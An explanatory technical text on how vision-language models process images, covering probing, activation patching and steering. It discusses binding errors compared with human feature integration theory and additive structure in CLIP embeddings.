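# Binding, counting and spatial relations inside vision-language models

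## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer, and how its parts are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. They can also make elementary mistakes about simple pictures, such as giving one object the colour of its neighbour, miscounting a handful of shapes, or mixing up left and right. To explain such a mistake, researchers have to find out what the network computes between the image and the answer.

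A vision-language model might be shown a white image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, then asked what colour the square is, how many shapes there are, and what is left of the circle. Red and blue both occur in the image, so the colour question depends on binding, the association of features that belong to the same object. The answer "two" describes the whole set of shapes rather than any single shape, and researchers call the number of items in a set its numerosity. "Left of the circle" is a relation between two places, which the network has to combine with the identity of whatever is at one of them.

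### From pixels to an answer

In most VLMs, a small network called a projector connects a vision encoder to a language model. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of models from Alibaba, calls this the common approach. LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, is about the simplest example, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step how it processes an image.

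LLaVA-1.5 takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, a size that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) chose in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* so that the model could pick up finer detail. It cuts the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. If the red square is 84 pixels wide and lines up with the grid, it fills 36 patches. A patch from its middle is plain red, so that patch alone can't show whether the shape is a square or a circle.

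The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It is a vision transformer, a network in which each layer updates every patch's vector with information from all the other patches. By the last layer, the vector for the plain red tile can also contain information about the edges and corners around it. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

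The projector then converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model takes as input. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with one matrix multiplication, $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $H$ holds the converted vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. The converted vectors are the image tokens, which Neo and colleagues call visual tokens, and each stands for a small region of the image. Projectors are still used with much larger language models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) train a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder to a large language model that had no vision, and keep the language model's weights fixed.

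The language model receives a single sequence of vectors, made up of 576 image tokens followed by the tokens of the question. A text token is a word or a piece of a word. A position code, in most current models a form of rotary encoding, marks each token's place in the sequence.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

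$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, called the residual stream, and $a_i^{l}$ and $f_i^{l}$ are what that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless another layer cancels it.

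An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions $j$ up to $i$, and sums the values in proportion to the match:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

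The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point in the same direction, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three image tokens become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head copies mostly the value of the token that scored 3. Queries and keys therefore determine how much of each token's value the head copies. Another learned matrix then maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

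Because $j \le i$, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The image comes before the question, so the question tokens can use information from the image tokens, but not the reverse. The vectors at the 36 red positions are therefore the same whether the user asks about colour, number or place, and all processing specific to the question has to happen at the text positions.

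To produce an answer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position in the sequence by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the colour question, "red" should get the highest probability. For a longer answer, the model appends the token it has produced to the sequence and runs again.

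Other models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in ways that an experimenter has to know about:

- Qwen2-VL merges each 2-by-2 block of patches into one image token. A 224-by-224 image gives 256 patches and 64 merged tokens, or 66 with the markers that open and close the image.
- Qwen3-VL has an extra route for visual information. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Someone who swaps only the image tokens at the input has therefore not swapped everything that the language model gets from the image.
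- The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no vision encoder at all, although its larger and smaller siblings do. A single matrix multiplication takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model.
- Flamingo and CogVLM, which *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) sets apart from the projector designs, interweave visual information with the language model's own layers.
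- In Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of the 24 language-model layers use linear attention, as *ReLoop-UME* (2026) notes. This is a cheaper variant, and the formula above does not describe it.

### Reading internal vectors

Researchers need access to a model's internal vectors to study these mechanisms, so they work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, the largest with 32 billion parameters. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses five, with 2 to 12 billion parameters each. Researchers can only infer whether the strongest commercial systems work the same way.

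The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects internal vectors from many images, labels each vector with a property (say, whether the token lies on a red or a blue object) and trains a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the VLM. If the classifier then gets new images right, the property is linearly decodable from the vector. Cui and colleagues, for instance, train probes on image tokens from 90 images to predict an object's place in a row of three, and test them on 30 other images. Because the probe is separate from the VLM, its success does not show whether the VLM uses the same information.

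Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of similarity between vectors. Suppose a researcher takes the last-token vectors from four images showing an object in each combination of colour (red or blue) and position (left or right). If the vectors encode mainly position, the two "left" vectors should be similar, as should the two "right" ones. If they encode mainly colour, the two "red" vectors should be similar, as should the two "blue" ones.

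Suppose, as a made-up example, that the measured similarities are 0.9 for the left pair, 0.8 for the right pair, 0.3 for the reds, 0.2 for the blues and 0.1 for each of the two pairs that share nothing. The researcher correlates these six values with the pattern each hypothesis predicts: 1 for pairs that should match and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 0.97 for position and −0.32 for colour. Assouel and colleagues do this at each layer to see where position dominates the vectors and where colour and shape do. Like probing, this method doesn't intervene on the model's computation, so the result is only a correlation.

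### Intervening

Activation patching changes the computation. The researcher runs the model on an original input $x$ and on a counterfactual input $x'$, saves an internal vector from the counterfactual run, and then repeats the original run with the saved vector in place of its own counterpart. Cui and colleagues write the result as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{int}} = f\left(x;\; h_l \leftarrow h_l(x')\right)$$

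which is the model's output on $x$ when the vector $h$ at layer $l$ comes from $x'$. Everything after the swap proceeds as usual. If the answer changes in the way that a hypothesis predicted, that is evidence that the vector plays a causal role.

Most of the skill in patching lies in choosing the counterfactual. For example, the original image might show a red square left of a blue circle, and the counterfactual a green circle left of a yellow square, with the question "What colour is the square?" for both. Without a patch, the correct answers are red and yellow. The patch copies the last-token vector at some layer from the counterfactual run into the original run. If that vector already contains the colour, the output becomes "yellow". If it contains something like "the object on the right", and later layers still have to retrieve the colour, the output becomes "blue", because the blue circle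 is on the right in the original image. If it contains neither, the output stays "red". Cui and colleagues base their test on this principle, using rows of three coloured squares.

Patching is weak evidence if the replacement reduces the model's output to nonsense. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the method works only where the internal vectors have enough structure for a replacement to change the model's behaviour without collapsing its performance. Ablation is a related but cruder method that does not try to steer the model towards a particular answer. Neo and colleagues replace the image tokens that cover an object with an average token, computed from 50,000 images, and count how often the model stops identifying the object. This test can show that the model needed those tokens, but not what they contained.

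Counting changed answers is also a coarse measure, since a patch can weaken "red" a great deal without toppling it. Assouel and colleagues therefore work with logits, in a causal mediation score:

$$s = \left(M(c^{\ast})[a^{\ast}] - M(c^{\ast})[a]\right) - \left(M(c)[a^{\ast}] - M(c)[a]\right)$$

In this formula, $c$ is the original input and $c^{\ast}$ is the same input with the patch in place. The correct original answer is $a$, and $a^{\ast}$ is the answer the hypothesis predicts after the patch. $M(c)[a]$ is the model's logit for answer $a$ on input $c$. The score measures how far the patch moved the model's preference from $a$ toward $a^{\ast}$.

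As a made-up example, let $a$ be "red" and $a^{\ast}$ be "blue", and suppose the unpatched model gives red a logit of 12 and blue a logit of 7, so blue is 5 lower.

| Patch | Logit for red | Logit for blue | Score $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of head A | 9 | 10 | (10 − 9) − (7 − 12) = 6 | blue |
| Output of head B | 10 | 9 | (9 − 10) − (7 − 12) = 4 | red |
| Output of head C | 6 | 1 | (1 − 6) − (7 − 12) = 0 | red |

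Head B matters even though the answer never changed, so counting answers would have missed it. Patching head C lowered both logits by 6. This is general damage that doesn't push the model toward blue, so the score is correctly zero. Assouel and colleagues average the score over 50 samples per condition. Cui and colleagues instead measure the average probability that the patched model gives to the predicted answer.

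Steering adds a vector, whereas patching replaces one. The researcher picks a direction $v$ in the residual stream, often the average vector for inputs with some property minus the average for inputs without it, and adds a multiple of it at chosen positions: $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$. If $v$ is the average for "object on the right" minus the average for "object on the left", the researcher checks whether adding it turns "left" answers into "right" ones. The residual stream suits steering because it is a sum, and later layers receive only the total. With a large $\alpha$, however, the total may be unlike anything the model produces on real images. A changed answer then shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it normally relies on it. Cui and colleagues apply a version of steering to ordinary photographs, amplifying a spatial signal that the image tokens already contain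 and counting how many wrong answers become right.

### Decodable versus causally used

A property is decodable from a vector if a probe can recover it. The model uses the property if changing it in that vector changes the output accordingly. Neither implies the other, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a probe on the last-token vector at some layer recovers, with 99% accuracy, whether a square is to the left or right of a circle. A researcher shows the model an image with the square on the left, asks what is left of the circle, and replaces the part of the vector that the probe relies on with the same part from an image with the shapes swapped. If the model still answers "the square", its answer does not depend on the position information at that point in the network, even though the probe can decode it. Attention heads can easily copy more information than an answer needs, and a probe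 can detect the unneeded information just as well as the information that matters.

Now suppose that the network stores the same relation in two entries of a vector, each either +1 or −1, with equal signs for "square on the left" and opposite signs for "square on the right". No straight boundary separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. A feed-forward block is not linear and can separate them, so the model answers correctly, and patching both entries flips the answer. The model uses the relation even though a linear probe fails to recover it. A more flexible probe would succeed, but its success would be less conclusive, because it may compute the relation itself from information that the model never combines.

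Null results from patching also need careful interpretation. The red square covers 36 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. If each token carries the colour, swapping one leaves 35 intact copies and the answer does not change, but swapping all 36 together might well change it.

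## The binding problem and human-like binding errors in models

To say what colour the square is, a network has to keep red together with the square and blue with the circle. Suppose it described the whole image with a single vector, the sum of one vector for each feature:

$$v = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

An image of a blue square and a red circle has the same four features. Because the order of addition makes no difference, this image gets the same vector, and no later layer that receives only $v$ can tell the two images apart. The sum doesn't record which features belong to the same object. A binding error is a report that assigns one object's feature to another, such as calling the red square blue. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the ambiguity with a red apple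 and a green pear, calls it the superposition catastrophe, and traces a simple form of it back to Rosenblatt in 1961.

A scene with one red square and one blue square is not ambiguous in this way, because swapping the colours gives a red square and a blue square again. But if $n$ objects all differ in both colour and shape, $n!$ pairings of colour and shape have the same sum. That is 2 pairings for two objects, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten.

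### Additive and conjunctive codes

The sum above is an additive code, which many papers call compositional. It represents a combination by adding the vectors of its parts. A conjunctive code has a separate unit or vector for every combination, so its representations of "red square" and "blue square" have nothing in common. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, an additive code needs 20 units and a conjunctive code needs 100. With 10 sizes as well, the numbers are 30 and 1,000.

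A conjunctive code always distinguishes the two images, but it needs many units and generalises badly. A network that learns something about red squares can't apply it to red triangles, because the two have no units in common. An additive code allows this generalisation through the shared "red" vector, but the sharing also makes binding errors possible.

A VLM represents an image with many vectors. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes 576 image tokens to the language model, so one token can encode both "red" and "square" and another both "blue" and "circle". Greff and colleagues call such an arrangement spatial slots. It removes only part of the ambiguity, because each slot corresponds to a place and an object can cover many places. The red square fills 36 tokens, which the network still has to group together.

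The other difficulty is that the answer comes from a single vector at the end of the sequence. Attention heads fill that vector with weighted sums over the image tokens, so information from different tokens is added together again. Suppose a head looks for a green L among 50 letters, each on one token, and each matching feature (green or L) adds 5 to a token's attention score.

| The other 49 letters | Score of each | Softmax weight on the green L |
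|---|---|---|
| Blue Hs | 0 | 99.8% |
| Green Ts and red Ls | 5 | 75% |

The interference grows with the number of letters that share a feature with the target. With only 4 green Ts and red Ls around it, the target would still get 97% of the weight. Even when the image has no green L, the head spreads its weight evenly over the green Ts and red Ls, so the vector it copies contains green, red, T and L in roughly equal parts.

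Greff and colleagues treat this as one part of a larger problem. A network has to divide raw input into entities (segregation), keep the information about each entity separate (representation), and relate entities to one another in new ways (composition). Among the remedies they survey is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies each object's feature vector $f_i$ by a role vector $r_i$ before adding:

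$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

If the square has role 1 and the circle role 2, a red square with a blue circle now gives a different total from a blue square with a red circle. The features are still added together, and only the roles distinguish the objects.

### Feature integration theory

Psychologists had already encountered this problem in human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and in parallel across the visual field, coding each dimension separately. In their account, identifying an object comes later and requires focused attention, which moves from one location to the next. Features that fall within the same fixation of attention are combined into one object.

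The theory makes a prediction about search. People should find a target with a unique feature equally fast however many other items there are. If only a combination of features sets the target apart, they should have to check the items one by one. In the first experiment, six people searched cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The conjunction target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. The feature target was a blue letter or an S, among the same distractors. Treisman and Gelade measured how much each additional letter added to the response time:

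| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (green T) | 28.7 ms per item | 67.1 ms per item |
| Single feature (blue letter or S) | 3.1 ms per item | 25.1 ms per item |

A search that checks items one at a time and stops at the target will check about half of them on average, so the slope when a target is present should be about half the slope when it is absent. The measured ratio for conjunctions was 0.43.

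With a single letter on the card, the conjunction target took no longer to find than the feature targets, so the difficulty arises only when there are other items to confuse it with. Two participants practised for 13 blocks without switching to parallel search. In a second experiment, colours and shapes that were harder to tell apart made search times rise nearly three times as steeply with the number of items, but the rise stayed linear. To test whether the conjunction target was hard only because it resembled every distractor, Treisman and Gelade had people search for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, which it also resembled. This search was slower than the one for coloured letters, but its times did not rise linearly with the number of items when the target was present.

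The theory also predicts that when attention is overloaded or a display is too brief, the features of unattended objects are "free floating" and can recombine into objects that are not there, which Treisman called illusory conjunctions. In an earlier study that Treisman and Gelade cite, people who responded too quickly to schematic faces made conjunction errors on about 20% of trials. According to *Illusory conjunctions*, a later re-examination, Treisman and Schmidt found in 1982 that people under load mistakenly combined features of different objects more often than they reported features that had not been shown. This difference did not appear without the load.

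Each of these findings has drawn objections. The 1982 experiment varied attention together with exposure duration, uncertainty about location and how soon people reported what they saw, so *Illusory conjunctions* set out to separate these factors. A more basic objection to the search slopes is that they can rise without serial checking. If a system processes all items at once but divides a fixed capacity among them, doubling the number of items doubles the time each takes, so search time rises in a straight line. Townsend (2016), in *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, therefore holds that slopes mainly measure capacity, and that flat slopes count against serial search but rising slopes don't establish it.

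Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, defends the use of slopes but abandons the division of tasks into "parallel" and "serial", because slopes from a large body of his laboratory's work formed a continuum. In his own model, Guided Search, simple features direct attention towards likely targets. If people know that the target is black and half the items are red, they skip the red ones and the slope halves. Humphreys, in *Feature confirmation in object perception*, concludes from later findings that feature integration theory has to allow for several forms of integration. The behavioural pattern that researchers went on to look for in VLMs is therefore better supported than the serial mechanism that Treisman and Gelade inferred from it.

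### Binding errors in vision-language models

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four commercial models (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) tasks with many objects. They hypothesized that VLMs fail on such tasks for the same reason people do when they must judge a scene at a glance.

The first task was visual search, with 4 to 50 distractors and 1,000 images in each version. In the easy version the models had to say whether there was a green circle among red ones, and their accuracy was perfect at every number of distractors. In the conjunctive version the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially with more. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, since the easy images were just as crowded.

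In the counting task, the models were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six upwards. People can judge only about four to six items without counting them. The models did best when all the objects had different colours and shapes, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, because identical objects draw on the same representational resources. This is a looser use of "binding" than usual, because if every object is a red circle, no colour can be assigned to the wrong shape, and the difficulty must lie in keeping the objects separate.

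The scene description task is a more direct test, in which the models had to list the colour and shape of every object in images of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each image, meaning sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model might report a yellow X. The features of these three objects add up to the same total as those of a yellow X and two green triangles. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects.

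However, the triplet count does not measure how ambiguous the sum is. Four objects that all differ in colour and shape contain no triplets, although their colours and shapes can be paired in 24 ways that give the same sum. If models worked from a single sum for the whole image, such scenes should be hard. The triplet effect suggests a different kind of interference, in which a model selecting an object by its features also picks up others that share one of them.

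In the last task, a visual analogy, the models had to choose the pair of objects related in the same way as a source pair. Campbell and colleagues presented the pairs either in one image or in three separate images. With separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91% to 99% on the analogy and from 85% to 100% on reporting all the features. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved every analogy in both conditions. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60% on the analogy, although it reported all the features correctly in both conditions, so identifying the features can't have been its main problem.

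Campbell and colleagues argue that the binding errors suggest the models have compositional representations, because a purely conjunctive code would not produce interference between objects. The models may have developed these representations because such varied training data forced them to generalise. Training a model on many multi-object tasks might therefore remove the errors only by making its code more conjunctive, which would make it generalise less well. The argument assumes that interference causes the errors. But a model might also miss a green L among 50 letters because it can't resolve small shapes, and the researchers could not look inside commercial models to check. In the search and counting tasks, they also asked the models to describe each shape before answering. This let the models go through the objects in turn, so the comparison with people who have only a glance is rather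 loose.

### Overlapping vectors and misdirected attention

Two years later, some of the same researchers looked for the interference inside open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed the model one letter at a time, in each combination of four colours and four shapes and at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the vector of the patch containing the letter over all positions, then compared the 16 averages by representational similarity analysis.

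An additive code predicts full similarity between identical combinations, intermediate similarity between combinations that share a colour or a shape, and the lowest similarity between those that share neither. A conjunctive code predicts that only identical combinations are similar. The measured pattern correlated at 0.93 with the additive prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

| Model | Correlation with additive pattern | Correlation with conjunctive pattern |
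|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The 0.63 correlation is weak support for conjunctive vectors because the two predictions overlap. If a shared feature counts as a similarity of one half, the ideal additive and conjunctive patterns correlate at 0.63, so a perfectly additive code would score that high too. The evidence for additive structure in Qwen2.5-VL is therefore stronger than the gap between the two correlations suggests. It is weaker for Gemma, which fits neither pattern very well. All of these results come from images of a single object, with nothing to confuse it with, so they show how the models encode a letter but not what goes wrong in a crowded scene.

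Haputhanthri and colleagues made images with 50 objects each. One was the target, and the rest were divided about equally into objects with the target's colour, objects with its shape, and objects with neither. Qwen2.5-VL directed its attention mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target, as the made-up letter example above would suggest. The researchers conclude that attentional interference causes the binding errors. This particular measurement is a correlation, however, since they did not redirect the model's attention to see whether the errors went away.

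They did intervene in their study of pointing. Molmo, a family of open models, learns to write the coordinates of each object before it gives a count. This training doesn't specify where the model should direct its internal attention. Yet in Molmo-7B the attention settles on one object at a time, and its centre matches the coordinates the model is writing, most closely in layer 19. The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one point with that for another and measured the effect with a mediation score like the one Assouel and colleagues use. The model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They call the heads responsible for it "search heads".

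The swaps also show that the model tracks which objects it has already listed. Given the attention pattern of an object later in its sequence, Molmo continued from that object and skipped those in between. When the pattern came from an object it had already listed, Molmo resumed where it had left off instead of starting again from that object. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers stopped even a few of them from attending to the image.

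The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another, the pointing version, to first list each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When the test images contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate. The researchers also trained both versions to count up to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger counts.

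The format of the pointing answers could explain part of the counting result, because the model numbers the objects as it lists them and can read the total off the last number. But a version that kept the numbers and descriptions and replaced the coordinates with dots did worse, as did one that gave each description before the coordinates. Writing down a location first seems to help the model pick out the right features. After training, the model also attended far less to distractors and more to the target. On photographs, though, even the pointing version struggled with counts within its training range, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that training on such artificial traces would work for a broad range of tasks.

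### How far the analogy with human vision goes

VLMs seem to register simple features in parallel. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed the same displays of 4 to 256 items to 1,250 people and three small models (two Gemini Flash-Lite models and Gemma-3-27B). When the target had a unique colour, people's response times barely rose with the number of items, and the models' error rates stayed below 5%. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates correlated with people's at 0.82. This correlation doesn't require a common mechanism, since some displays may be harder for any system to search. Not all models show the contrast between easy and hard search. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet made more errors in conjunctive search as the number of items grew, but Llama 90B made many errors in every condition.

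Feature integration theory also assumes that the visual system codes colour and shape separately and has to join them by location. In a VLM, one vector at one position can hold both colour and shape, so some of the joining happens before the language model starts. The similarity results support additive coding within that vector, which only partly resembles the theory's separate feature maps. Binding errors could still arise in the encoder or when the language model reads the tokens, and later sections cover both possibilities.

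Focused attention has no direct counterpart in a single pass through a transformer, because an attention head weighs all positions at once instead of moving from one to the next. Zhang and colleagues caution against equating transformer attention with human visual attention, citing work that found it to be closer to grouping by similarity. A model can work serially only by producing tokens one after another, as Molmo does when it points. The closest human comparison to a model answering directly is a person who gets only a glance at the display.

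Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, treats the number of reasoning tokens a model produces before answering as a counterpart to human response time. With a red T among black Ts, GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens however many letters there were. With a red T among red Ls and black Ts, it used about 5 more tokens for each additional letter. The resemblance to human search fails when there is no target. People took 25.7 ms per item when the target was absent and 9.2 ms when it was present. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens per item when the target was absent (2.9, against 5.0 when it was present), so it was evidently not checking every letter before it answered "no".

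The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested also behaved unlike people on displays without a target. People took longer on these displays and were more accurate, while the models tended to give one answer, "present" in some conditions and "absent" in others. The models' error rates reached 40 to 50% on the hardest conjunctive displays, about the same as always giving one answer. To keep this kind of bias from inflating the results, *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on images with a target and accuracy on images without one, so a model that always says "no" scores zero instead of 50%.

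The evidence on illusory conjunctions in models is incomplete. Treisman and Schmidt based their case on the finding that people mixed up features that were present more often than they reported features that were absent. Campbell and colleagues measured the edit distance between the true list of objects and the model's list, which doesn't separate these two kinds of error. Mixing up features would produce the increase in edit distance with triplets, but the increase is only indirect evidence of mixing.

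Newer models put the most pressure on the claim that binding needs serial processing. Wick tested a range of them on the red T among red Ls and black Ts, with 50 images at the largest size of 32 letters:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% (chance) |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |
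| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |

Sonnet 4.6's gain with reasoning fits the idea that serial processing helps. Opus 4.8's results fit it less well, because the model typically spent about five tokens on a trial, too few to go through 32 letters in writing. It also found a black T among black Ls without error at every display size, using three or four tokens. Both frontier models still found the red T after Wick had blurred the letters almost beyond recognition, so small shapes were not an obstacle either. These displays had at most 32 letters, far fewer than the 256 items on which the small models failed, so they do not show how the newer models would do with 256.

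Interference between additive vectors may therefore be a matter of degree. In the made-up example, a head that adds 10 instead of 5 to the score for each matching feature gives the green L 99.8% of the weight, even among 49 letters that share a feature with it. The head doesn't need a vector for every combination or a serial search to do this. Wick could observe only answers and token counts, so her results don't show whether Opus 4.8 separates objects in this way or has learned something closer to a conjunctive code.

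## Additive structure in CLIP embeddings and the bag-of-words claim

CLIP, whose image encoder supplies LLaVA-1.5 with its patch vectors, scores how well a caption fits an image by reducing each to a single vector and comparing the two. Whatever CLIP records about which colour goes with which shape has to fit into those vectors. In 2022 two groups of researchers concluded that CLIP treats images and captions as unordered collections of concepts, or "bags of words". Later experiments found that the vectors do contain binding information, but the comparison between image and caption makes almost no use of it.

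### CLIP's training objective

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. At each step the model takes a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder turns image $j$ into a vector $v_j$, and a separate text encoder turns caption $k$ into a vector $u_k$ of the same length. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption and converts each image's similarities into probabilities:

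$$S_{jk} = \frac{v_j^{\top} u_k}{\lVert v_j\rVert\,\lVert u_k\rVert}, \qquad p(k \mid j) = \frac{\exp(\tau S_{jk})}{\sum_{k'=1}^{N}\exp(\tau S_{jk'})}$$

Here $\tau$ is a learned scale. The loss for image $j$ is $-\log p(j \mid j)$, which is small when the image's own caption scores far above the other captions in the batch. A corresponding loss is used for choosing the image that goes with each caption. The objective is called contrastive because training only has to raise the similarity of true pairs relative to the mismatched pairs in the same batch.

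CLIP's image and text encoders exchange no information before their embeddings are compared. In LLaVA-1.5 the tokens of a question can attend to particular image tokens, but CLIP has to compress the image without access to the caption.

### Why an additive code can't tell the captions apart

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is the sum of one vector per component. For captions that combine a colour and an object, this means

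$$u_{(\text{colour},\,\text{object})} = u_0 + u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{object}}$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the embeddings. The difference between "a red bike" and "a blue bike" is then the same vector as the difference between "a red house" and "a blue house". To find the vector for red, one averages the embeddings of all the red captions and subtracts $u_0$. Trager and colleagues call the results "ideal words", since they differ from the embeddings of the actual words.

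CLIP's caption vectors come close to this pattern. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in various states, classifying an image normally means comparing it with 28,175 captions, one for each attribute-object pair. With ideal words, 360 vectors are enough, and accuracy on the pairs rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a second dataset, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

These captions describe one object each. Suppose the same structure held exactly for two objects, and each color word contributed the same vector whichever noun it described. The captions "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" would then have the same vector $u$, because an additive code doesn't represent which color belongs to which shape. Every image would therefore give both captions the same score, $v^{\top}u$.

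Adding word order to the code doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each colour word contributes one vector as the first colour in a caption and another as the second, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the red vector minus the blue vector in those two positions. For an image vector $v$ (with the caption vectors scaled to equal length), the score of "red square and blue circle" minus that of "blue square and red circle" is $v^{\top}(d_1 - d_2)$. The score of "blue circle and red square" minus that of "red circle and blue square" is $-v^{\top}(d_1 - d_2)$. If the image shows a red square and a blue circle, both differences should be positive, but they have opposite signs. The model therefore gets one comparison wrong whenever it gets the other right.

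Trager and colleagues also prove, under a mild condition on the image vectors, that embeddings are decomposable exactly when the model treats the components as independent given the image. Independence causes no problem for a picture of one red square. For a red square and a blue circle, the correct probabilities of the short captions "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" are ½, 0, 0 and ½. Each colour and each shape has probability ½, so independence would give every caption ¼. An additive code is therefore adequate for single objects but not for scenes like this one with two.

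### The evidence from 2022

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. In its attribute test, a model had to choose between two captions for a photograph, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 cases, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 63% on the relation test, which measures, for example, whether a model can tell a dog behind a tree from a tree behind a dog.

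BLIP and X-VLM did better than CLIP on the attribute test, scoring 88% and 87%, although BLIP still gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a picture of a horse eating grass. In a test of word order, the models chose between a correct caption and four scrambled versions. CLIP chose the correct caption for 46% of images from COCO and 59% of those from Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. Guessing would give 20%, so CLIP was somewhat sensitive to word order.

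Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the captions in standard retrieval benchmarks, where a model has to find the caption that belongs to an image. Most models did only slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the other captions in a benchmark, or in a training batch, rarely using the same words in a different arrangement. If the alternatives to "red square and blue circle" are about dogs and pasta, any one of the four content words is enough to identify the right caption. A model can therefore achieve a low contrastive loss without learning to bind.

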